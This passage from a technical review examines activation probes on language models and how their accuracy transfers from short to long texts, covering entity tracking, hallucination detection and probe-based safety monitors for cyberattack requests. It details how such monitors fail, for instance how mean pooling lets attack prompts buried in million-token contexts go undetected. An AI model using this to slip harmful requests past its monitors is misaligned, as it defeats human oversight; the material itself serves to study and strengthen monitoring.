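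Errors in finding the words may have caused more of the loss than errors in matching them. On the stories, the separate probes found the exact set of names in 99% of stories, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors are independent, all four sets would be right in 68% of stories (0.99 × 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.85), and matching errors would account for the further fall to 55%. If the word errors tend to occur in the same stories, matching accounts for more of the loss.

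When the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, overlap on the stories fell to 0.32, about what random matching would give. If every word is found but assigned to a random person, three of the six recovered facts are correct on average. The recovered and true facts together then make nine different facts, so the overlap is around 3/9. The probes for single words therefore contribute very little to identifying who has what without a second step that links the words.

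However, a text with two people and six facts is much simpler than a typical document. With three people, the method did not clearly separate the second from the third, although experiments that swapped activations showed that the relevant directions distinguished them. Feng and colleagues conclude that their method may be too noisy for more than two people.

Later work suggests that reading only the last token would be a poor alternative. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probes Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. The results indicate that the model does not consistently store the contents of all the boxes at the final token. Accuracy can be misleading here because each box holds at most three of the 100 possible objects, so a probe that always reports "not in this box" is right for at least 97 of them.

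Older results came from models whose encoders let each token use the text after it as well as the text before it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied a probe for a beaker's contents to the tokens that described its initial contents, in BART and T5. In a model that uses only earlier text, those tokens can't contain information about what someone later pours into the beaker, so a probe has to read a later token to detect the change.

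### When the model's answer is wrong

A model may answer a question about a long text incorrectly even though its activations contain information that would help it. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct a list of 100 random key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In another task, the models had to answer a question using 30 documents, only one of which was relevant. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the position of the relevant pair or document.

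For the keys, the probe was always almost perfect at some layer, even when the model gave the wrong value. For the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers. The comparison favours the probe, because choosing one of 100 positions is easier than reproducing a long random value, and because Lu and colleagues report results for the probe's best layer. They also acknowledge that a model can locate a document and still fail to answer correctly from it.

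The researchers trained these probes on long prompts, so the study did not test short-to-long transfer. However, information about items in the middle of the prompt took more layers to become readable, and for documents in the middle, the probe's accuracy peaked and then fell in later layers. A layer chosen on short prompts could therefore be too early or too late for a passage in the middle of a long one.

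Feng and colleagues provide stronger evidence of the same kind, because their probes recover the facts themselves and were trained on short templates. When they put "Always answer the opposite" before the stories, the exact-match score of the model's own answers fell from 0.93 to 0.04, while the probes' score stayed at 0.55. However, the model answered wrongly because it was following the instruction, not because it misunderstood the story.

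In both cases, the model's answer would be a bad label for what its activations contain. If a frozen probe's output differs from the model's answer about a long document, a researcher has to check the document to find out which is wrong.

### What generated stories leave untested

None of these language-model experiments compares a probe's scores for the same sentence alone and inside a human-written document. Busigin and Pinter's experiment comes close, but it places single words in Wikipedia sentences. Deniz and colleagues compared isolated sentences with whole stories that people had told, but they measured brain responses. Generated stories are a weaker substitute for human-written documents.

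Abdelwahab and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and label both the training texts and the stories. A probe could have learned how GPT-4o tends to express ambition, and would then do well on the stories but worse on a novel. The prompt also required the concept to be "obvious" in the joining sentences, whereas a human writer might only hint at it.

The selection of stories made the test easier still. The researchers kept a story only if GPT-4o labelled both joining sentences, and no others, as containing the concept. This removed stories with borderline sentences, which a monitor would have to score in real documents. The instructions for the negative training texts also excluded anything that showed the opposite of the concept. The probes therefore never had to learn to distinguish "He had no interest in promotion" from a sentence that expresses ambition, and the stories contain few, if any,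 sentences that show the opposite of the concept.

The concept's position is another problem, because it always occurs in a sentence that joins two paragraphs. Such sentences often describe a decision or a change of plan, and the probe may respond partly to that. The researchers could test this easily by running the ambition probe over the envy stories. If the score also rises at the joining sentences in those stories, the probe is responding to something other than ambition.

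The old books that supplied the templates would make a good test on human writing, because each template is a passage of one to three sentences whose original chapter is still available. One group of annotators could label the passages alone, and another could label them after reading the preceding pages. If the two groups' labels differ, adding those pages should change the probe's score at the passage's final full stop to match. Any change in the score when the labels agree is unwanted interference from the context.

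## Long generated answers: probes for invented facts

The clearest comparison of short and long training data comes from research on hallucinations, the false details that language models include in otherwise plausible answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained some linear probes on short answers and others on long ones, then tested all of them on both lengths. The probes trained on long answers did nearly as well as the others when tested on short answers. The probes trained on short answers fell behind by a much wider margin when tested on long ones.

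### How the researchers labelled invented details

A long answer usually mixes true and false details, so a single label for the whole answer gives little information about where the errors are. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled entities (names, places, dates, quantities and citations). An entity has a clear first and last token, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of its sentence. The probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented entity, so it can flag an error while the model is still writing.

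The prompts for the long answers come from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from an extension about ten times as large that includes biographies, court cases and requests for references. Each prompt asks for as many specific details as possible, which gives the model many chances to invent something. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and checked them. An entity counts as invented if Claude found it to be wrong or could not verify it. A real name can also count as wrong if it appears in a false statement.

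The short answers are responses to TriviaQA questions. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, in equal numbers. Each short answer has one labelled entity, the answer to the question.

The probe is a logistic regression on a layer about 95% of the way through the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Training gradually shifts its emphasis from all the tokens to the highest-scoring token in each entity, because an error is often in only part of the entity, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

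Obeso and colleagues also built probes with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable parts to the model's own layers. These probes were more accurate, but they change the activations as well as reading them. The comparison of training lengths used only linear probes, on Llama-3.1-8B, with three training runs for each size of training set.

### Transfer in each direction

When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on short answers. When tested on long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones at every training-set size, even though training on more short answers improved their scores. One caption in the paper gives this second difference as under 0.10.

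The remaining explanation for the gap is the short-trained probe's weights. A bad threshold can't explain it because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and dilution over a long document can't because the test scores each entity separately. The information the probe misses must also be present in a form that a weighted sum can detect, since the long-trained reference probe detects it from the same tokens at the same layer.

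The transfer from long answers to short ones shows that a single direction works fairly well for both lengths and that training on short answers did not find it, much as isolated sentences did not determine the weight on the toy network's third number.

This test probably understates the problems that a probe trained on short answers would have as a live monitor. The AUROC covers only the entities that Claude marked, not the ordinary words between them. A one-sentence trivia answer contains few ordinary words, so training on such answers does little to teach a probe to give those words low scores. Obeso and colleagues report no miss rate or false-alarm rate for these probes on long answers.

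### Could the amount of data explain the gap?

The gap appeared with equal numbers of short and long answers, so the number of answers can't explain it, but the number of labelled entities might. If each long answer contains 30 labelled entities, 1,000 long answers provide 30,000 labels, while 1,000 short answers provide only 1,000. A fairer comparison would match the number of labelled entities, for example by using only one from each long answer.

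Still, the number of labels is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The probes trained on long answers also had more labels when tested on short answers, yet they did slightly worse there than the probes trained on short answers. The match between training and test data must therefore matter as well.

One difference is that the long answers are more varied. TriviaQA answers are mostly typical quiz answers, while the long answers include journal references, legal citations and dosages. The long answers also place each entity after a different stretch of text, which may train the probe to ignore whatever that text adds to the activation. A broader set of short questions might close the gap if the range of entities matters most, but if the preceding text matters most, researchers would have to put such text in front of the short questions.

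Obeso and colleagues don't separate the effect of the range of entities from that of the preceding text. They report that their main linear probe, trained on a mixture of short and long answers, did about equally well on all common types of entity in long answers. It also scored 0.856 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training, and 0.854 on LongFact. Breaking down the short-trained probe's score by type of entity would do more to separate the two effects. A gap confined to citations and statistics would suggest that the range of entities was the cause, while a gap of the same size for ordinary names would suggest that the preceding text was.

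The choice of layer could also contribute to the gap. Obeso and colleagues compared training on short and long texts only at layer 30 of 32, and Busigin and Pinter's word probe transferred much worse at deeper layers. The gap might therefore be smaller in the middle of the network.

### A probe may learn uncertainty instead of error

Short and long answers also contain different kinds of error. When a model gets a trivia question wrong five times out of five, it often lacks the relevant knowledge and may show visible uncertainty. A probe can then do well by detecting that uncertainty. The table shows how well different methods detect errors in Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of ten sampled answers or continuations are spread.

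| Method | AUROC on short answers (TriviaQA) | AUROC on long answers (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.938 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.719 |
| Linear probe trained on both lengths | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| LoRA probe trained on both lengths | 0.965 | 0.894 |

Plain entropy beats the linear probe on short answers but is much worse on long ones. A probe that had learned to detect uncertainty from trivia questions would therefore lose a lot of accuracy on long answers. The transfer results fit this explanation well. If the long-trained probes had an AUROC of around 0.85, as the main linear probe did, then the short-trained ones had around 0.75, close to the figure for entropy. This is only suggestive, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different errors. A direct test would be to check whether the short-trained probe's scores follow entropy within long answers.

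Uncertainty works less well in long answers, probably because the model has more freedom there. After "She won several prizes, including the", a model may be unsure which of four real prizes to mention first. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence in how it expresses a claim more than its confidence that the claim is correct.

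Qin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B split its answers to LongFact prompts into separate claims, checked the claims with Google Search, and kept 223 true and 223 false ones. Neither probability nor entropy separated the two groups reliably better than chance, whether averaged over all the tokens, only the least certain ones, or only those in entities. Obeso and colleagues got a better result from entropy, 0.74. This may be partly because they scored the entity as it appeared in the answer, while Qin and colleagues scored separate claims.

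Qin and colleagues conclude that output probabilities and entropy, which they call "internal states", are not enough to detect hallucinations in long answers. This conclusion doesn't extend to activations. In the same paper, a small nonlinear network trained on activations classified LongFact claims with 74.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false ones. For comparison, an AUROC of 0.854 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 77% if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width.

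They apply the probe to each claim in a new prompt, with a question about whether the claim is true, so the rest of the long answer can't interfere. This requires an extra step to extract the claims and another pass through the model, and it can't flag an error as the model writes it. The method might suit someone who has a good probe for isolated statements but no labelled long answers.

The same setup gives a little evidence on whether longer answers contain errors that are harder to detect. Qin and colleagues also used LoRA to train the model as a detector, and split the results by the length of the original answer. Balanced accuracy was 74.4% for answers under 500 tokens, 77.2% for 500 to 1,000 tokens and 75.1% for longer ones. The test set contained at most a few hundred claims, so differences this small mean little, but accuracy did not decline steadily with length. The detector judged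 each claim separately from its answer, so these results don't show how the surrounding text affects detection.

### Errors that depend on earlier errors

In a long answer, a model may invent a book and then give its year of publication. The year is false because the book doesn't exist, but the model may still give it with high confidence because it has already named the book. Trivia answers rarely contain one invented fact that depends on another, so a probe trained on them might detect the invented title but miss the year.

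Other errors misstate how real things are related. In the long answers, Claude marked the phrase "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator both exist, so a probe that only detects unfamiliar names would miss an error in what the phrase says about them. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to such errors.

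Their experiments don't measure how much each kind of error contributes to the gap. If dependence on earlier errors is important, the short-trained probe should do relatively well on the first invented entity in an answer and worse on those that follow from it. The existing labels would allow at least a rough test of this.

### Are the labels comparable?

The labels for long answers are much less reliable than those for short ones. Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages to test the labelling procedure. The procedure found 81% of the errors, but it also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked.

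Random labelling errors would shrink a gap between two probes tested on the same labels rather than create one. Suppose half of the entities that Claude marks are invented, and Claude wrongly labels 15.8% of the other half as invented. About 14% of the "invented" labels would then be false, so a true gap of 0.12 would appear as 0.10.

Systematic errors are a more serious problem. Claude may label an obscure but correct detail as invented because it can't find a source. A probe trained on long answers could learn to flag obscure details, and these flags would count as correct under the test labels. A probe trained on trivia questions with known answers wouldn't have this advantage. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 label 224 of the test answers again, and a probe's AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923. This shows that the labels don't depend much on which Claude model produces them, but two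 closely related models may share a bias. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 entities, but that sample is too small to detect such a bias.

The trivia labels have a different problem, because they cover only questions with five right or five wrong answers and leave out those the model sometimes got right. Long answers still contain such cases, so the short-trained probe is tested on borderline entities that were missing from its training data. Differences in labelling could therefore account for some of the 0.10, though probably not all of it.

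### Probes trained and tested on long answers

Later work confirms that probes trained on long answers can do well on other long answers, but it adds little evidence about transfer. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B on labels from the same labelling procedure. On LongFact, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.902 and a small nonlinear network had 0.953. Obeso and colleagues reported 0.838 for a linear probe on the same model, after training on 2,000 long answers.

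Liang and Wang report AUROC and accuracy values that are identical to four decimal places for each probe. These are different measures, so one column may be a copying error. The nonlinear network's advantage nearly disappears at a false-alarm rate of 10%, where the network catches 70% of invented entities and the linear probe catches 69%.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) asked three models to answer LongFact prompts in up to 256 tokens and in up to 1,024. For each method, they chose the best layer on the shorter answers and kept it for the longer ones. They trained new detectors at each length, so only the choice of layer had to transfer.

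The table gives results at both limits for a last-token probe and for the paper's detector, a small network that combines the strongest features from all tokens. GPT-5 mini judged each answer as a whole from memory, without web search.

| Model | Mean length in tokens | Training answers judged false | AUROC, last-token probe | AUROC, all-token network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 → 391 | 90% → 91% | 0.648 → 0.748 | 0.781 → 0.861 |
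| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 → 922 | 12% → 7% | 0.619 → 0.669 | 0.750 → 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 → 983 | 15% → 4% | 0.655 → 0.720 | 0.781 → 0.788 |

Every score in the table rises with answer length, so a layer chosen on answers of about 200 tokens can still be useful at nearly 1,000. Fujikawa and Sato did not repeat the search on the longer answers, so another layer might work better there.

A layer chosen on one-sentence answers might transfer less well to long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for the last-token probe was 14 of 32 on all four sets of short questions, but 30 on LongFact answers of up to 256 tokens. The all-token network used layer 14 for both, so the best layer may depend on whether the detector uses the last token or all tokens, as well as on the length of the text.

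### Asking for length changes the errors

Asking for longer answers also changed how often the models made errors, so the rising scores don't show that errors are easier to find in longer text. With the original prompts, GPT-5 mini judged 83.6% of Mistral-Nemo's answers and 72.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's to be false. With prompts for about 180 words on three numbered aspects, the rates fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that doesn't reliably follow instructions, barely changed.

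The further fall at 1,024 tokens is odd, because a longer answer makes more claims and so should be more likely to contain an error. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, 18% of answers with ten claims would contain an error, compared with 55% of answers with forty. Either the models wrote safer, more general text when asked for longer answers, or the judge applied a looser standard to them. In both cases, the answers labelled "false" at the two lengths differ in kind.

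The fall also left very few false answers to train the probes on. At the higher limit, the training sets contained 69 from Mistral-Nemo and 35 from Llama-3.3-70B. Fujikawa and Sato accept that they can't attribute the changes in AUROC to length alone.

The comparison by Obeso and colleagues also can't show that length itself caused the gap, because their short and long answers differ in subject matter, types of error and labelling method as well as length. It is still good evidence that someone who wants to monitor long answers for invented facts should train probes on long answers.

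Because a model writes its own answers, a researcher can't change the length of an answer and keep everything else the same. But a probe can also be run on one model while it reads another model's answer. Obeso and colleagues did this with LoRA probes from five models, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. A researcher could therefore take a sentence containing an invented name from one model's long answer, have another model read the sentence alone and within the full answer, and compare the probe's scores for that name.

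## Very long prompts with one relevant passage

Obeso and colleagues scored each entity separately, but a monitor that decides whether to block a prompt has to combine its scores into a single number. On a very long prompt, the rule for combining them, called the pooling rule, can matter more than the probe's weights. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.69% of the short attack prompts and 99.13% of the long ones. Another linear probe, with the same kind of training but a different pooling rule, missed only 1.73% of the long ones, although it raised far more false alarms.

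### Five ways to pool token scores

Let *s*(*t*) be the probe's score at token *t* of a text with *n* tokens. These are the main rules for computing a single score *S* for the text:

- **Mean:** *S* = (*s*(1) + … + *s*(*n*)) / *n*
- **Maximum:** *S* = the largest *s*(*t*)
- **Maximum over sliding windows:** *S* = the largest value of (*s*(*t* − *w* + 1) + … + *s*(*t*)) / *w*, where *w* is the number of tokens in a window
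- **Moving average with maximum:** *S* = the largest *m*(*t*), where *m*(0) = 0 and *m*(*t*) = α*s*(*t*) + (1 − α)*m*(*t* − 1)
- **Attention weighting:** *S* = *a*(1)*s*(1) + … + *a*(*n*)*s*(*n*), where *a*(*t*) = e^*g*(*t*) / (e^*g*(1) + … + e^*g*(*n*))

In the last rule, *g*(*t*) sets how much each token counts towards the total. It is a second weighted sum of the token's activation, with its own learned weights.

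EleutherAI credits Kantamneni and colleagues with the first attention probes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) brought the maximum over sliding windows to probing in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using 40-token windows. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the moving average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained a probe on average activations and switched to the moving average only at test time, with α = 0.5, which puts 94% of the weight on the latest four tokens.

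Cunningham and colleagues convert each token's score to a number between 0 and 1 before taking the moving average. A single high-scoring token among tokens near 0 can then raise the average to at most 0.5, so it can't push the average past a threshold above 0.5. The formula that Kramár and colleagues give averages the raw scores, so one token with an extreme enough score can push the average past any threshold.

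The table applies the rules to an invented probe that detects whether a text mentions a medical condition. Ordinary tokens score −2, the three tokens of "has severe asthma" score 4 each, and the threshold is 0. The window is three tokens long, α is 0.5, and the attention rule uses each token's score as its *g*(*t*). In the last column, the text mentions no condition, but the word "Cancer" in "Tropic of Cancer" scores 3.5.

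| Rule | Phrase in 6 tokens | Phrase in 1,000 tokens | Phrase in 900,000 tokens | "Tropic of Cancer" in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.98 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Attention weighting | 3.99 | 1.29 | −1.99 | −0.92 |
| Moving average with maximum | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Maximum over sliding windows | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.17 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

Taking the mean already misses the relevant phrase in a 1,000-token prompt. Attention weighting stops detecting it at some length between 1,000 and 900,000 tokens. The other three rules detect it at any length, but two of them also wrongly flag mentions of the Tropic of Cancer.

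### How averages dilute a passage

If *k* of the *n* tokens score higher than the rest by *d*, the sum of the scores rises by *kd* and the mean by *kd*/*n*. For the asthma phrase, *k* is 3 and *d* is 6, so the mean rises by 18/*n*. The mean has to rise by more than 2 to pass the threshold, which happens only in texts of fewer than nine tokens. In a text of 900,000 tokens, it rises by 0.00002.

A lower threshold would solve this if ordinary text always averaged exactly −2, but the average will vary with subject and style. Suppose its standard deviation across texts is 0.1. The phrase adds only 0.018 to the average of a 1,000-token text, so the AUROC is about 0.55 if the averages are normally distributed. Texts with the phrase would then often score below texts without it, so moving the threshold can't help much.

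Attention weighting dilutes more slowly. If the relevant tokens have a *g* that is higher than the rest by *h*, their share of the total weight is

*k*e^*h* / (*k*e^*h* + *n* − *k*)

With ten relevant tokens and *h* = 6, the relevant tokens' share of the weight is 67% in a text of 2,000 tokens and 0.4% in one of 900,000. To keep that share at one half or more, *h* must be at least ln((*n* − *k*)/*k*), which is 5.3 for the shorter text and 11.4 for the longer one. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for the attention inside language models. The required gap grows slowly with length, but training a probe only on short prompts does nothing to encourage a gap of 11. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if *g* stays within fixed limits, every token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, which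 makes dilution inevitable.

One remedy is to multiply *g* by a factor that increases with the length of the text. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on an artificial task where an attention layer must find the right items in a table of cards. The paper uses a temperature, which divides the scores, so a lower temperature has the same effect as a larger factor. The best fixed temperature for tables of 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competitors worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

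EleutherAI's version of the attention probe adds a learned constant times the token's position to *g*, which could cause problems in long text. A constant of 0.01 gives the last of 200 tokens about seven times the weight of the first, which may be sensible for short texts. At 900,000 tokens, the same constant would put nearly all the weight on the last few hundred tokens and almost none on a passage in the middle. Kramár and colleagues' formula has no such term.

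### How a maximum adds false alarms

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because ordinary tokens can't lower it. But every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold by mistake. If an ordinary token does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate for a text of *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the medical probe wrongly flags one ordinary token in 100,000, such as "Cancer" in a shipping report that mentions the Tropic of Cancer. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 0.02% for a text of 20 tokens, 2% for 2,000 tokens and 99.99% for 900,000.

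This fault is much easier to correct than dilution. If ordinary tokens' scores follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 4.26 standard deviations above their mean for a text of 1,000 tokens and 5.61 for a text of a million, an increase of only 1.35. If the scores are averaged instead, the passage in the longer text would have to score a thousand times further above the rest to have the same effect. Real scores probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the threshold may have to rise further.

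Averaging over a window before taking the maximum reduces the effect of single odd tokens. If the tokens vary independently, a ten-token window cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Averaging also dilutes short passages. The three-token asthma phrase raises the average of a ten-token window by 1.8 instead of 6, which isn't quite enough to pass the threshold. The window should therefore be about as long as the shortest passage the probe needs to detect.

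Some detectors instead take the maximum of each activation coordinate across tokens, then apply the probe to the resulting vector. This can give a higher score than any single token does. With weights (2, 1), tokens at (4, 1) and (2, 3) score 9 and 7, but their coordinate-wise maximum is (4, 3), which scores 11. In a very long text, the pooled vector could be far from any token's activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which compared pooling rules on environmental, social and governance topics, notes that the coordinate-wise maximum is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. The maximum still worked best on the social and governance tasks, while reading the last token worked best on the environmental one.

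Fujikawa and Sato also use max pooling over features to detect invented facts. On Mistral-Nemo, its AUROC was higher than that of mean pooling by 0.081 at the 256-token limit and by 0.121 at the 1,024-token limit. The larger gap at the longer limit is consistent with the dilution account, but they trained new detectors at each length, and the kinds of error also changed.

### Short training prompts, million-token tests

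Kramár and colleagues read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google. They trained several designs of probe on 3,175 examples. Their attention probes are not linear, because each activation first passes through a small network with two layers of 100 units. Their sliding-window version computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens,

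(*a*(*t* − 9)*v*(*t* − 9) + … + *a*(*t*)*v*(*t*)) / (*a*(*t* − 9) + … + *a*(*t*))

and takes the largest, where *v*(*t*) is the token's score. It has ten sets of attention weights, called heads, by default.

The table gives the error rates on attack prompts and on ordinary traffic. The probe in the fourth row used attention weighting during training and took the maximum separately for each head during testing. Only the last row's training data included long prompts.

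| Probe and pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in testing | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Attention in sliding windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
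| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean-pooled linear probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of long ordinary prompts, so at this threshold it barely distinguished between them. Attention weighting did a little better, as the theory predicts. The paper says at one point that attention probes "overtrigger" on long contexts, but its own results show missed attacks and no false alarms. The plain maximum instead gave false alarms on 44% of ordinary prompts.

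Miss rates are lower on long attacks than on short ones in four of the six rows. The long prompts contain different requests, which may be easier, and taking a maximum over more tokens tends to raise every prompt's score, so the lower rates don't mean that a million tokens of code make an attack easier to find. Comparing pooling rules on the same long prompts is therefore safer than comparing one probe's miss rates on short and long prompts.

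Long prompts are also hard for detectors other than probes. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, to classify the prompts, and it missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones.

### Wrong pooling or wrong direction?

The first two rows of the table separate the effect of the pooling rule from that of the direction fairly well. Both linear probes learn their weights from average activations on short prompts, and they differ mainly in how they combine the token scores at test time. The moving-average probe flagged 98.27% of long attacks and 13.55% of long ordinary prompts. The average of its two error rates was 7.6% on long prompts and 6.2% on short ones, compared with 49.8% and 7.4% for the mean probe. Changing the pooling rule would not have helped if a million tokens of context had turned the attack direction by 90°, so most of the mean probe's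 failure on long prompts must come from pooling.

However, the two probes may not have exactly the same weights. For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained probes from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They also chose a separate threshold for each design using the same data.

The choice of seed is unlikely to explain the mean's failure. Its weighted average error over all the test sets was 0.064 with the median seed, 0.062 with the chosen seed and 0.061 with the best of the hundred. The seed mattered more for the moving average, whose error was 0.086 with the chosen seed and 0.047 with the best one. Some of its false alarms may therefore be due to an unlucky seed.

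The threshold contributed to the false alarms. An alternative analysis in the paper weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as a miss, instead of ten times, which favours higher thresholds. The moving average then missed 4.76% of long attacks, with 4.19% false alarms. That is about three more missed attacks per hundred than with the original weighting, but less than a third as many false alarms. The mean-pooled probe missed every long attack. A threshold chosen on short prompts is too low for a maximum over long ones. A few hundred long ordinary prompts would be enough to set a better one, and they are easy to collect because they don't need to contain attacks.

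The false-alarm rate also grew much more slowly with prompt length than the independence formula predicts. The moving average flagged 1.01% of short ordinary prompts. If these averaged 10,000 tokens, a 900,000-token prompt would be equivalent to 90 of them, and the formula would predict a false-alarm rate of 60%. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, it would predict over 99.9%. The actual rate for long prompts was 13.55%. Either false alarms cluster in certain prompts, such as those with code for security tools, or the code that fills the long prompts triggers the probe less often than users' own requests do.

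### What training has to do with pooling

Taking a maximum at test time works much better with some probes than with others. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe in sliding windows and took a plain maximum at test time. It missed 1.73% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.85%. A probe trained with ordinary attention weighting and tested the same way had a false alarm rate of 43.97%.

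A likely reason is that ordinary attention training doesn't control the score of every token. If a token gets almost no weight, its score has almost no effect on the training error and can be arbitrarily high. Taking the maximum ignores the attention weights, so it picks out these high-scoring tokens. In a ten-token window, each token competes for weight with only nine others, so more tokens affect the training error. This explanation is untested, and the results are quite unstable. With 20 heads instead of ten, the window-trained probe had a false-alarm rate of 6.53% under the plain maximum, and the designs that take a plain maximum varied most from seed to seed.

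*Attention at Absolute Zero* describes a related problem on another artificial task, in which a network learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. When the researchers replaced its attention weighting with a maximum and gave it sets of 4,096, it was right only 36.3% of the time. Its scores contained small errors that depended on an irrelevant property of each item. In small sets the priorities were far enough apart for these errors not to matter, so training never removed them. In sets of thousands, the gap between the top two priorities was smaller than the errors. A probe for medical conditions could fail in the same way if training on short texts never requires it to score "asthma" above the most misleading token in an entire codebase.

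Taking the maximum also works badly if the probe was trained on different tokens from those it scores. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of each text, then took the maximum score over all the relevant tokens. The AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The paper attributes this to the mismatch and notes that it did not test directions estimated from all the tokens. A probe that will score every token should therefore be trained on every token, as the mean-trained linear probes were.

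Automated search led to similar designs. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they selected for further tests use something close to a maximum for each head. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.72%, again without training on long prompts.

### What long training data buys

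Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on them from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.17%. This confirms that attention weighting can recover the relevant information from long prompts, and the probe serves as a rough reference for the others. The sliding-window probe came close, with a miss rate of 3.03% and a false-alarm rate of 1.23%, after training only on short prompts.

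The difference between the two probes may be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues removed long attacks whose request also appeared in the short training data, which left 436 of 2,147. Most of the published miss rates match whole numbers out of 231, which suggests that they were measured on 231 attacks. If so, the sliding-window probe missed seven, and the 1.34% miss rate of the probe with long training data would correspond to about three. That probe's figures don't fit the same totals exactly, so its test set may have been slightly different.

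Training on long data cost 22 times as much, mostly because the activations are so large. Gemini's dimensions are not public, but if each activation had 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations for a million tokens would take up 8.2 gigabytes, and those for a thousand such prompts would take up 8.2 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues had to write their own data-loading software, which used the processors about five times more efficiently, and train on smaller batches.

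A 22-fold increase may be acceptable to a company that trains one probe and uses it for months. It matters more when researchers want to compare thousands of designs, as in the AlphaEvolve search. The increase also applies only to training. When the probe is in use, even attention weighting needs just a running average and a running total of the weights for each head, which the probe can update with each new token.

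Training a mean-pooled linear probe on long prompts would take little memory, because the average activation of a million-token prompt is a single vector. But the attack would still be diluted, contributing only *kd*/*n* to the score. The paper doesn't report results for a linear probe with a moving average trained on long prompts, which would be the right reference for the linear probes. Without it, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap between the moving average and the sliding-window probe comes from the sliding-window probe's small network.

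### When the relevant information is spread out

On shorter texts, averages can do better than maxima. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on generated text to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which an AI system's answer could lead to serious harm, and tested them on six other datasets with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The best rules included the mean, attention weighting, and a variant of attention that uses each token's own score as its *g*(*t*). Reading only the last token consistently worked poorly. The maximum and the maximum over sliding windows nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues but did worse on the other datasets.

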